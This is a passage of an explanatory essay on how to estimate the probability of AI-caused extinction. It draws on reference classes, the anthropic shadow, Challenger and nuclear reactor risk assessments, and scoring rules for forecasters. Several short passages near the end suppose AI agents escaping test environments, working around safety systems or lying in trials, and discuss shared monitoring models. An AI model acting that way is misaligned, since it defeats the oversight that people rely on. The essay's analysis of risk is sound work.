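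The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Freitas-Groff first treats the invention of superhuman AI as a single event, then treats every AI company, patent or publication as a separate system with its own small risk. The second method gives a probability of extinction ten to a hundred times higher. If each system independently had a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, a hundred of them would together have a 9.5% chance. Real systems would share many faults and safeguards, so their risks would not be independent, but a forecaster still has to decide whether to count one trial or thousands.

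Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other's class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that surveying the classes at least shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a given number. To get a probability of extinction above 50% from history, a person has to rely heavily on what humans did to large animals.

### How long humans have survived

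*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) sets a limit on the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes combined, including any that nobody has thought of. If that risk were a constant 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving for 200,000 years, a cautious age for our species, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten, so the risk is probably below that too. Dating humanity from the 315,000-year-old fossils in Morocco lowers the 1 in 87,000 limit to 1 in 137,000, and dating it from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000.

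Other evidence is consistent with this. A typical mammal species has at most about a 2 in a million chance of dying out in any year. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

The limit applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined over that time. People survived 200,000 years without nuclear weapons or AI, so that record can't be used to judge whether they can survive with them. Even some natural dangers may have grown. A disease that would once have killed people in only one valley can now spread by plane. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the limit does not account for how old threats might interact with the weak points of modern civilisation.

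Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, roughly 150 times the highest natural risk consistent with the human record. Nearly all of that 10% must therefore come from a danger our ancestors never faced. People who give high estimates already say this, but it means they can't cite the general fragility of species as support.

### Nobody can record their own extinction

Even a history this long may be misleading because of the anthropic shadow, the undercounting of disasters that would have left no observers. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that it distorts risk estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, which are based on the past frequency of these events. In an extreme version of the argument, intelligent life needs more than four billion years to evolve, so every intelligent species will find that its planet has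 gone at least that long without being sterilised, however often this happens to other planets.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their limit. They supposed that after humans evolved, some further step, such as language or science, had to happen before anyone could study the past. If that step can happen by chance at any time, the limit rises by less than a factor of two, however slow the step usually is. In a world where species typically last 1,000 years, the few that develop science before dying out will have done so unusually fast, and will have a history of about 1,000 years. Ours is 200,000 years long, so we probably don't live in such a world.

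The result changes if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop. Every species that reaches science would then have a long history and could learn nothing from its length. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. Signs of art and advanced tools appear in parts of Africa 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before similar behaviour became widespread in Europe, so the timing seems to have varied a great deal.

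In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas objects to the whole idea. He discusses a standard analogy in which Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She can learn nothing about small fish from her catch, just as we supposedly can learn nothing about fatal disasters from our history. But suppose she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The big holes are then evidence that there are no small fish, even though she could never have caught one. Thomas thinks our existence is like the holes in the second net. We could not have observed our own extinction, but we are more likely to be here at all if extinction is rare.

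In a hypothetical group of 2,000 young planets, 1,000 are safe and all of these eventually produce scientists. The other 1,000 are dangerous, and only ten of them do. Of the 1,010 planets with scientists, 1,000 are safe, so a scientist who knows only this much should be 99% confident of living on a safe one. A history without extinction is therefore informative, even though every scientist looks back on one.

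The case is harder if the 2,000 planets are either all safe or all dangerous. Scientists then exist on 2,000 planets or on 20, and either way they all see no catastrophe in their past. They should still favour safety if their own existence is better evidence for a universe with 2,000 inhabited planets than for one with 20, but philosophers have not settled whether it is.

The dispute over observer effects matters for natural disasters because their record is so long. It matters less for AI, because 70 years without a catastrophe is little evidence about the risk even if no observer effect distorts it.

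### Predictions of doom that failed

People have often predicted the end of the world, and it has not ended. As a reference class, these predictions seem to strongly favour the sceptic. As ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins recount, some writers have warned for half a century that population growth could bring down civilisation, but researchers increasingly expect the world's population to peak and begin to fall this century. Others feared that particle colliders might create a black hole or destroy the Earth in some other way.

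A list like this can't contain a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down, so it would show a 100% failure rate even if some of the dangers had been serious. By Thomas's reasoning, our survival is still evidence against the people who made the predictions, and its strength depends on how many predictions there were and how likely they said extinction was. If fifty independent warnings had each given a 10% chance of extinction by a date that has now passed, the chance of surviving them all would be about 0.5% if the warnings were accurate, and we could conclude that such warnings tend to be exaggerated. With five warnings, the chance of survival would be 59%.

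Few warnings are that precise. Estimates of the danger from one collider, the RHIC in New York, ranged from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100,000. The collider has since run for years without disaster, as people at both ends of that range expected. The better argument for its safety was that cosmic rays had long been producing much more energetic collisions without harm. For AI, the closest natural experiment is the arrival of humans among the other animals, which is much less reassuring.

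Some warnings also don't come true because people act on them. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making "mirror bacteria", which might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. If everybody complies and no disaster follows, someone carelessly compiling a list of past warnings in 2050 could record this one as another false alarm.

Another problem is that the estimate depends on the length of the list. After fifty failed predictions, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1.9% chance of being right. Adding 450 failed prophecies from street preachers lowers that to 0.2% without adding any evidence about AI. A fairer list would include only warnings from people with technical knowledge who described how the disaster would happen and by when. It would also cover disasters that leave survivors, since someone would then be able to record the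 warnings that proved right.

A listener who wants the likelihood ratio of a warning could use such a list to estimate how often experts raise the alarm when there is no danger, but not how often they raise it when the danger is real.

### Using several classes at once

Base rates are still useful. Freitas-Groff cites research by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and by Tetlock that favours starting from past cases and then adjusting. But a forecaster who looks at the results before choosing a comparison can find one to support almost any conclusion about AI. A few rules make this harder.

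Forecasters should name the reference classes, and the weight each will get, before working out any rates. Davidson comes close to this by listing the classes, seeing what each implies, and weighting them by relevance. A forecaster who decides that primates are the right comparison only after seeing that humans give 50% and primates 0.11% has chosen the class for its result.

The forecaster should also report the spread, because a reader who sees only "4%" can't know that Freitas-Groff's class averages for extinction run from 0.005% to 6.7%. Leaving out one class at a time helps show how much the result depends on each. With equal weights, the five averages for extinction have a mean of 2.6%. Leaving out the species class lowers it to 1.6%, so this class matters but does not account for the whole result.

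A forecaster who adjusts the base rate should name a difference between AI and the comparison class and say how much it changes the odds. Suppose a forecaster starts at 4%, or odds of 1 to 24, and points out that companies can test an AI before releasing it, whereas mammoths could not test humans. If the forecaster thinks this halves the odds, the estimate falls to about 2%. A critic who thinks testing is unreliable can then dispute the halving without arguing about the rest of the estimate.

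The difference must also be one that the class doesn't already reflect. Someone who starts from the animals that humans wiped out can't raise the estimate again on the grounds that AI would be more intelligent than people, unless they think the intelligence gap would be wider than the one between humans and mammoths.

Forecasters can occasionally base the adjustment itself on data. Humans evolved alongside the large animals of Africa and Eurasia, and 11–26% of those died out. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62–80% did. Forecasters therefore have a reason to start from the lower range if they expect AI to improve slowly enough for people to adapt, and from the higher range if they expect a sudden jump.

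## How well have experts estimated technological failures that had never happened?

Engineers sometimes have to estimate how often a machine will fail before any has failed. If the machine stays in use, people can eventually compare the estimate with the actual failure rate. Nobody will be able to do that for extinction, but spacecraft and nuclear reactors have failed often enough for us to see whose estimates were reasonably accurate and what evidence they used.

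### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. At that rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Working engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100.

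NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, a rate of about 1 in 68. Comparing the engineers' estimate with this rate makes them look a little better than they should, because Feynman interviewed people after the Challenger accident, when 1 in 100 was easier to say. The 110 flights after Challenger, one of which ended in disaster, are a fairer test. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in those flights was 67% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and 0.11% if it was 1 in 100,000.

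The pessimists based their estimates on past rocket flights. NASA's range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 of them and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature rocket, and that great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets carried no crew. With people on board, they wrote in 1985, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

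He made a similar estimate for the main engines, which had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of a surprise was 1 in 500 per engine per flight. NASA's own engineers put the total risk from the engines at 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and the managers, again, at 1 in 100,000. No main engine ever destroyed a shuttle, but 135 flights are too few to distinguish a risk of 1 in 300 from one of 1 in 100,000.

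The managers also misread their near misses. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, which the designers had not expected. In tests, a ring failed only when it was cut three times as deep as the erosion, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman argued that if a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

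The officials gave most of the weight to the safe landings, and likelihood ratios show how large a mistake that can be. As an invented example, suppose that a dangerous joint shows erosion on 30% of flights and a sound one on 1%, and that a dangerous joint destroys one flight in 50. Three flights with erosion multiply the odds that the joint is dangerous by 27,000, while three safe landings reduce those odds by only about 6%.

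### Adding up a meltdown

The first official estimate for nuclear reactors came from a poll. In 1957, a government study described a hypothetical accident in which a reactor lost its cooling water, the emergency cooling and containment both failed, and 3,400 people died. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability at around 1 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). It also admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude".

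The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) replaced the poll with probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the probability of a large accident from the probabilities of small failures. The work took 70 person-years. The team began with event trees, each of which starts from a fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. To estimate how often a system would fail, they drew a fault tree, which starts from the failure and works back to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it.

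In a simplified version, a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and the emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if a single valve sticks. Each pump fails 1 time in 100 and the valve 1 time in 10,000. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000, so the cooling fails about 2 times in 10,000 and the core melts about twice in 10 million years. But if one pump failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other pump, such as careless maintenance, both pumps fail about 1 time in 1,000. The risk of a melted core is then more than five times higher, even though each component is as reliable as before.

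The study estimated that a core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years, give or take a factor of five. American commercial reactors had by then run for only about 200 reactor-years without a melted core, a record that would have been unsurprising even if the true rate were ten times higher. The team could not prove that they had thought of every accident, but considered it unlikely that they had missed an important one. Nor was the atmosphere neutral, since some officials wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history.

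After much public criticism of the study, the Commission appointed a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but said the error bounds were "greatly understated". They couldn't tell whether the estimate itself was too high or too low, because the study had probably given too little weight to failures with a common cause but had also ignored operators' ability to improvise in an emergency.

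The panel's most striking example was the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the nuclear reaction, would all fail. The study used two models. One assumed that the rods failed independently, which gave 1 in a trillion, and the other assumed that one failure in a hundred disabled all three, which gave 1 in a million. The study then took the geometric mean of the two, 1 in a billion. The ordinary mean would have been about 1 in 2 million, and the panel considered the first model's figure absurdly low. The panel wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary. In March 1979, part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

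### What the reactors did

In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) counted eight commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel had melted in 15,247 reactor-years through 2012, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. Three of the eight were at Fukushima in Japan, where a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns in 2011. Counting them as one accident gives about one per 2,500 reactor-years. If the 1975 estimate applied to the whole world, it was therefore too low by a factor of eight to ten.

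At the study's central estimate of one melted core in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of six or more accidents over the period in question was about 1 in 7,000. At its upper limit of one in 4,000, the chance was 19%. The wide error bounds were therefore more useful to readers than the central estimate, although the Lewis panel thought they should have been even wider.

The study covered only American water-cooled reactors, so it may not be fair to judge it on the whole world's record. Raju's list includes Chernobyl, which was a very different Soviet design, and two French gas-cooled reactors, in one of which only 50 kilograms of fuel melted. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article in the journal *Nuclear Technology* named after the study's official number, compared the study with the record of American, foreign and naval reactors and concluded that the study's core-melt probability could not be an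 underestimate. That now looks too confident, since the reactors that melted at Fukushima were of American design.

Counts also vary with the definition of an accident. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors* counts ten in 19,000, treating Fukushima as one event, and gives reasons to think today's risk is lower than this record suggests. By any of these counts, accidents have been more frequent than the study's central estimate.

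The experts polled in 1957 did worse. If Chernobyl is the only accident that resembles the one they had in mind, the actual rate has been about one in 15,000 reactor-years, some 65 times their estimate. Their error is partly excused because Chernobyl lacked the kind of containment building they were assuming. Of the nuclear estimates, this poll most resembles a survey about AI extinction, because the experts estimated the probability of the whole disaster at once.

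Fukushima also shows that a fault tree can leave out a single cause of many failures. The site had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju calculates that if each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, 12 would fail together about once in 100 billion years. The tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. Manufacturers have nevertheless claimed core-damage rates below one in a million reactor-years for newer designs. The record of older reactors can't disprove these claims, but it gives buyers good reason to ask which floods and earthquakes the calculations cover.

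### When the calculation itself may be wrong

When experts estimate the risk of a disaster that then never happens, we learn much less about how good their estimate was. Before the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere by fusing its nitrogen. They calculated that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, so the reaction would die out. The atmosphere did not ignite, as they expected, but this does little to confirm that they were right to be so sure, because even if the true chance of disaster had been 1 in 100, the test would have had a 99% chance of going well.

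Nine years later, designers from the same laboratory predicted that a bomb called Castle Bravo would explode with the force of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons, and the fallout fatally injured a Japanese fisherman. The designers had understood the general physics but had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo to illustrate a problem with all very low estimates. A scientific report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound. The probability a reader needs is

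P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. The reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(*X*) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about 1 in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the report's own number smaller would change almost nothing. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recalls a talk in which a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 1 in 10⁴⁰. Nobody is that unlikely to have made an error.

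A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones do. They also describe a flaw in the safety case for the RHIC, the New York collider. One influential paper had used an argument of about 30 steps to calculate an upper limit on the risk of 2 in a billion per year. After the collider had run for five years, two other researchers noticed that the argument relied on the Earth's survival without allowing for the anthropic shadow, the fact that nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. Their repaired argument gave a limit of 1 in a trillion, so the flaw was serious but did not mean that the collider was more dangerous.

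The weak point in the formula is the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues acknowledge that people have very little idea what value to use. In the example it is 1 in 1,000, but if it were 1 in a million, the total would be only 2 in a billion. The best remedy they offer is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. They also argued that if such black holes lasted and were dangerous, similar ones made by cosmic rays would long ago have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still see today.

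(The same caution applies to criticism of the nuclear industry. In a simplified model, Raju gives a probability of about 4 in a trillion trillion that the core-damage rate is as low as 1 in 10 million reactor-years. The chance of an error in Raju's model is far greater than that.)

For estimates of AI risk, the formula pulls the extremes towards the middle. Huang's estimate of zero assumes that his reasons are right, so allowing for the chance that they are wrong can only raise it. The same allowance lowers Yampolskiy's 99.99%. If a reader gave the argument behind it a 5% chance of being wrong, and put the risk at 20% in that case, the estimate would fall to about 96%.

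Ord and colleagues say that correcting for the chance of a flawed argument matters little for moderate probabilities. That is true if flaws are rare, but arguments about AI are less secure than collider physics. If there is a 30% chance that the reasoning behind a 10% estimate is wrong, and we know nothing about the risk in that case, the total risk could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, so the correction widens the estimate without showing whether to raise or lower it.

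### Choosing the cases

The Shuttle and the reactors are famous because something went wrong, so they don't show that experts generally underestimate new dangers. Suppose 1,000 machines each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and their designers have estimated that chance perfectly. On average, one machine will cause a disaster. Later writers will cite its designers' low estimate as an example of overconfidence, and overlook the same estimate for the 999 machines that caused no disaster.

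A collection of scares, such as the fears that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere or that a particle collider would destroy the Earth, would suggest the opposite conclusion. That collection is as biased as the other one, for the same reasons that any list of failed predictions of doom is biased.

Estimates for reactor components come close to a fair sample, which would include estimates whether or not an accident followed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared the failure rates used in risk assessments with the later performance of selected components and found them generally consistent. Early assessments relied on expert judgement to estimate how often the faults that begin an accident would occur, and those estimates turned out to be too high. But experts probably underestimated the risk to the plant as a whole.

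Some of that optimism may have come from analysts overlooking ways an accident could happen. Their estimates improved because accidents and new studies kept revealing what they had missed. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, analysts added detailed models of fires. In 1990, a French study found that the risk while a reactor was shut down or running at low power could be comparable to the risk at full power, so analysts had to model those conditions too.

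### Which of these does AI have?

The Challenger engineers could use the record of 2,900 rocket flights, but today's AI experts have no comparable record of superhuman systems that succeeded or failed. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) understates this difference. It argues that the two groups are in much the same position, with evidence that differs only in degree, because the engineers also lacked large statistical trials.

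In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to apply the nuclear method to AI, but they admit that AI lacks the basis for it. An analyst can divide a power station into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each fails and combine the rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Unlike a valve, an AI system may also look for a way around the safety system and fail in ways its designers never considered. They write that, for a traditional risk assessor, this is like modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

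Their framework therefore starts from a system's capabilities, knowledge and tools. Assessors trace how each might lead to harm in society, and also work backwards from possible harms. They then place the likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card. Bands avoid the false precision of a figure like 7.08 in 10 million, which one manufacturer gave for its reactor. But they are still mostly judgement, and the framework does not yet have a track record of bands that later experience has confirmed.

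Small AI failures can be measured in repeated trials, as engine failures were. People can give a model the same task thousands of times and count how often it lies or breaks a rule. But developers keep replacing the models, and a failure rate measured on one may not hold for the next. Feynman's extrapolation from one 250,000 seconds of operation to another depended on the engine staying roughly the same. The count is also weak evidence about whether a failure would spread into a catastrophe, because that depends on how people and institutions respond.

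Near misses, which Carlsmith calls warning shots, are also available as evidence, but the eroded seals are a reason to interpret them carefully. If an AI agent escapes from a test environment and does no damage, its developers can treat the lack of damage as a safety margin or the escape as a design failure. Feynman would have treated it as a design failure until somebody understood why the agent had escaped and why the escape had stopped where it did.

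The Lewis panel accepted that subjective estimates can be accurate. Its example was betting odds on horse races, which are very accurate in the long run because the people who set them have seen many races. The *Reactor Safety Study* used expert judgement for individual steps, often ones the experts knew well, but not for the probability of a core melt as a whole. The panel was most concerned about steps that nobody had any experience of, such as a reactor's pressure vessel bursting. People who give a p(doom) usually judge the whole disaster at once, and nobody has experience of most of its later steps. Carlsmith's six premises are laid out much like an event tree, but even their probabilities are not based on failure data.

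Where data were lacking, the panel recommended using the trees to map how an accident could unfold and setting limits on the risk where possible, without pressure to quantify the rest. An AI developer could do the same now. Its map might show that two safeguards depend on the same monitoring model, just as the generators at Fukushima were all exposed to the same wave. The developer could then give the safeguards separate monitoring models without knowing whether the chance of disaster was 1% or 10%.

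## How can calibration be tested before the event has happened?

Nobody could score a forecast of human extinction after it came true, but the people who make such forecasts also answer questions whose outcomes anyone can check, about wars, prices and the abilities of new AI models. How well these checks test their p(doom) estimates depends on how many resolved questions it takes to expose a bad estimate of a rare event, and on whether people who judge ordinary events well also judge extinction risk well.

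### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability *f* that a forecaster gave and the outcome *x*, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(*f* − *x*)².

The logarithmic score is −ln(*f*) if the event happened and −ln(1 − *f*) if it did not. With both written this way, a lower score is better.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, no event |
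|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 0.00000001 | 9.21 | 0.0001 |

Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really think. Suppose you believe an event has a 30% chance. If you say 30%, your expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. If you say 10% or 50%, it is 0.25, which is worse. The unsquared gap between forecast and outcome is not a proper score. You would expect a gap of 0.42 if you said 30% but only 0.30 if you said zero, so you would score better by calling unlikely events impossible.

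Earthquake researchers for years ranked their models by an improper score that works like a betting pool, treating each model's probabilities as bets against the others. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) proves that with three or more models in the pool, the highest expected score can go to a model that is further from the truth than its rivals. If most of the other models overestimate the risk, a model gets a better expected score by underestimating it.

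Of the two proper rules, the logarithmic score penalizes ruling out a rare event much more heavily. If the true chance of an earthquake is 1 in 1,000, a forecaster who says zero has a better expected Brier score than one who says more than 2 in 1,000. Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster who said zero gets an infinite penalty if the earthquake happens. Serafini and colleagues therefore suggest using the logarithmic score where overconfidence could lead to deaths.

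In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster with only a vague idea of the risk will report the high end of the range, for fear of the huge penalty for a low number if the event happens. But a forecaster who finds 0.1% and 10% equally plausible gets the best expected logarithmic score by reporting the mean, 5.05%. That is about half the higher figure and 50 times the lower one, but it is also the forecaster's actual probability of the event, so the scoring rule hasn't distorted the estimate.

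### Calibration without insight

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. Take 100 events, of which 10 happen. Ann gives every one of them 10%. She is perfectly calibrated, and her average Brier score is 0.09. Bob gives 40% to 20 of the events, of which 8 happen, and 2.5% to the other 80, of which 2 happen. He is perfectly calibrated too, but his score is 0.0675, because he can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Statisticians call this ability resolution, and the Brier score combines it with calibration:

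Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution.

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. For a base rate of 10%, it is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. Ann's resolution is zero and Bob's is 0.0225.

Both abilities matter for AI. Someone who gives 3% to every alleged threat to humanity might be well calibrated over a long list of them and still have no idea whether AI is one of the dangerous ones.

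### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record can expose a forecaster who overestimates rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G reports it too, but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. They estimate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better average score than G with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

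If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 1% of the events have a probability below 1%, and G's floor affects only those events. On them, the expected harm to G's score is only about 0.0025 on the logarithmic score and 0.000033 on the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the gap between F and G is a hundred times smaller, 0.000025 on the logarithmic score and 0.00000033 on the Brier score.

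Against this tiny gap stands a lot of luck. A forecaster who says 50% or 80% will often get a bad score through no fault of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so an average over *N* forecasts has a standard deviation of √(0.1/*N*). For luck to shrink to the size of the gap, *N* must be about

0.1 ÷ gap²,

which comes to 160 million for the logarithmic score and 900 billion for the Brier score. Being 95% sure takes several times more, but the orders of magnitude are right.

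However, Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that F and G answer different questions. Most of the luck in the calculation comes from that. It is like comparing two golfers who have played different courses in different weather. If F and G answer the same questions, they give identical forecasts on 99% of them and get identical scores, whatever happens, so the luck on those questions cancels. The gap is still 0.000025, but the variance of the difference between their logarithmic scores is now only about 0.000025 as well. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, we need about

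2.7 × variance ÷ gap² ≈ 2.7 ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 108,000

questions. (The 2.7 is the square of 1.645, the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 95%.) So roughly 100,000 questions do the work of a hundred million.

Events with a 50% chance also don't help reveal G's fault. If F and G answer only questions with true probabilities under 1%, the gap and the variance are both about 0.0025, and roughly 1,000 questions are enough. When both answer the same questions, the Brier score requires slightly fewer than the logarithmic score, about 80,000 without this restriction and 800 with it, so a trillion questions are no longer needed. In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, but an organiser could pick questions to which at least one of the two forecasters gives 1% or less.

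A thousand questions is still a lot, and only about five of the events would happen, so much of the result would depend on those five. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, proves something similar for forecasts of how large extreme losses or errors might be. The number of extreme outcomes limits such a comparison, however many ordinary days the data include.

A better average score may also fail to convince a sceptic. Serafini and colleagues give the example of two models that forecast earthquakes in 10,000 small areas. One gives each area a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other gives a third of that, so the expected number of areas with an earthquake is about 10 under the first model and about 3 under the second. With a standard allowance for chance, the data favour the higher forecast only if more than 12 areas have an earthquake, and the lower forecast only if fewer than 2 do.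 A count from 2 to 12 favours neither. If the higher forecast is exactly right, it will score better than the lower one about 87% of the time, but by a convincing margin only about 21% of the time.

### Three hundred quiet forecasts

You can check a forecaster's calibration using only their own track record. Suppose they gave a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events and none happened. If 1% was right, the chance of that was 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, which is evidence that 1% was too high. For other small probabilities, evidence this strong requires a run of events that all fail to happen, and the number needed is roughly 3 divided by the probability. That is about 100 events for the 3% that domain experts gave for AI extinction in the 2022 tournament, about 800 for the superforecasters' 0.38%, and about 30,000 for a forecast of 1 in 10,000.

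This changes the conclusion to draw from another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, in which one forecaster puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at one in a million. If they gave those same probabilities for 300 other events and none happened, that outcome would be about 20 times as likely under the second forecaster's estimates as under the first's. Estimates of 1 in 10,000 would do almost as well. A few hundred questions can therefore show that 1% is too high, but not how far below 1% the true figure lies.

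The events also have to be independent. A forecaster who gives each of 50 countries a 1% chance of being attacked with nuclear weapons has made something closer to one forecast than to 50, because a single war might include many of those attacks.

Scores based on only a few unlikely events can favour forecasts that are too low. If ten independent events each have a 5% chance of happening, there is a 60% chance that none of them happens. In that case, a forecaster who said zero for every event gets a perfect score and beats one who correctly said 5%. Coelho found this bias in financial data when comparing risk models for seven stock indices over windows of 250 trading days. When a standard statistical test found the less cautious model significantly better, the ranking on the remaining days contradicted that result 18.4% of the time, compared with 6.9% when the test favoured the more cautious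 model.

So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare events, at least for overestimates around 1%. Their other objection, that skill at ordinary questions may not carry over to human extinction from AI, is harder to answer.

### What the tournament's first results showed

The 2022 tournament on existential risk included 172 questions, partly to find out whether forecasters who are more accurate in the short run tend to hold particular views about the long run. By the middle of 2025, 38 of the questions had an outcome, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the forecasters performed.

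They did badly on AI. Four questions covered progress on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
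| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they weren't independent, because one general acceleration in AI drove all four. If we treat them as a single surprise of average size, the evidence favours the experts by about 3 to 1.

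Across all 38 questions, though, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate only where that change came.

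Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. The Institute points out that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Such questions, like the ten events above, favour whoever predicts the least change. This only partly excuses the forecasters, because they could have predicted little change too.

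Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks. The most accurate quarter and the least accurate quarter did not differ consistently in their views on extinction. This is the result that matters most for p(doom), because if the accurate participants had clustered around one figure, outsiders would have had some reason to prefer it.

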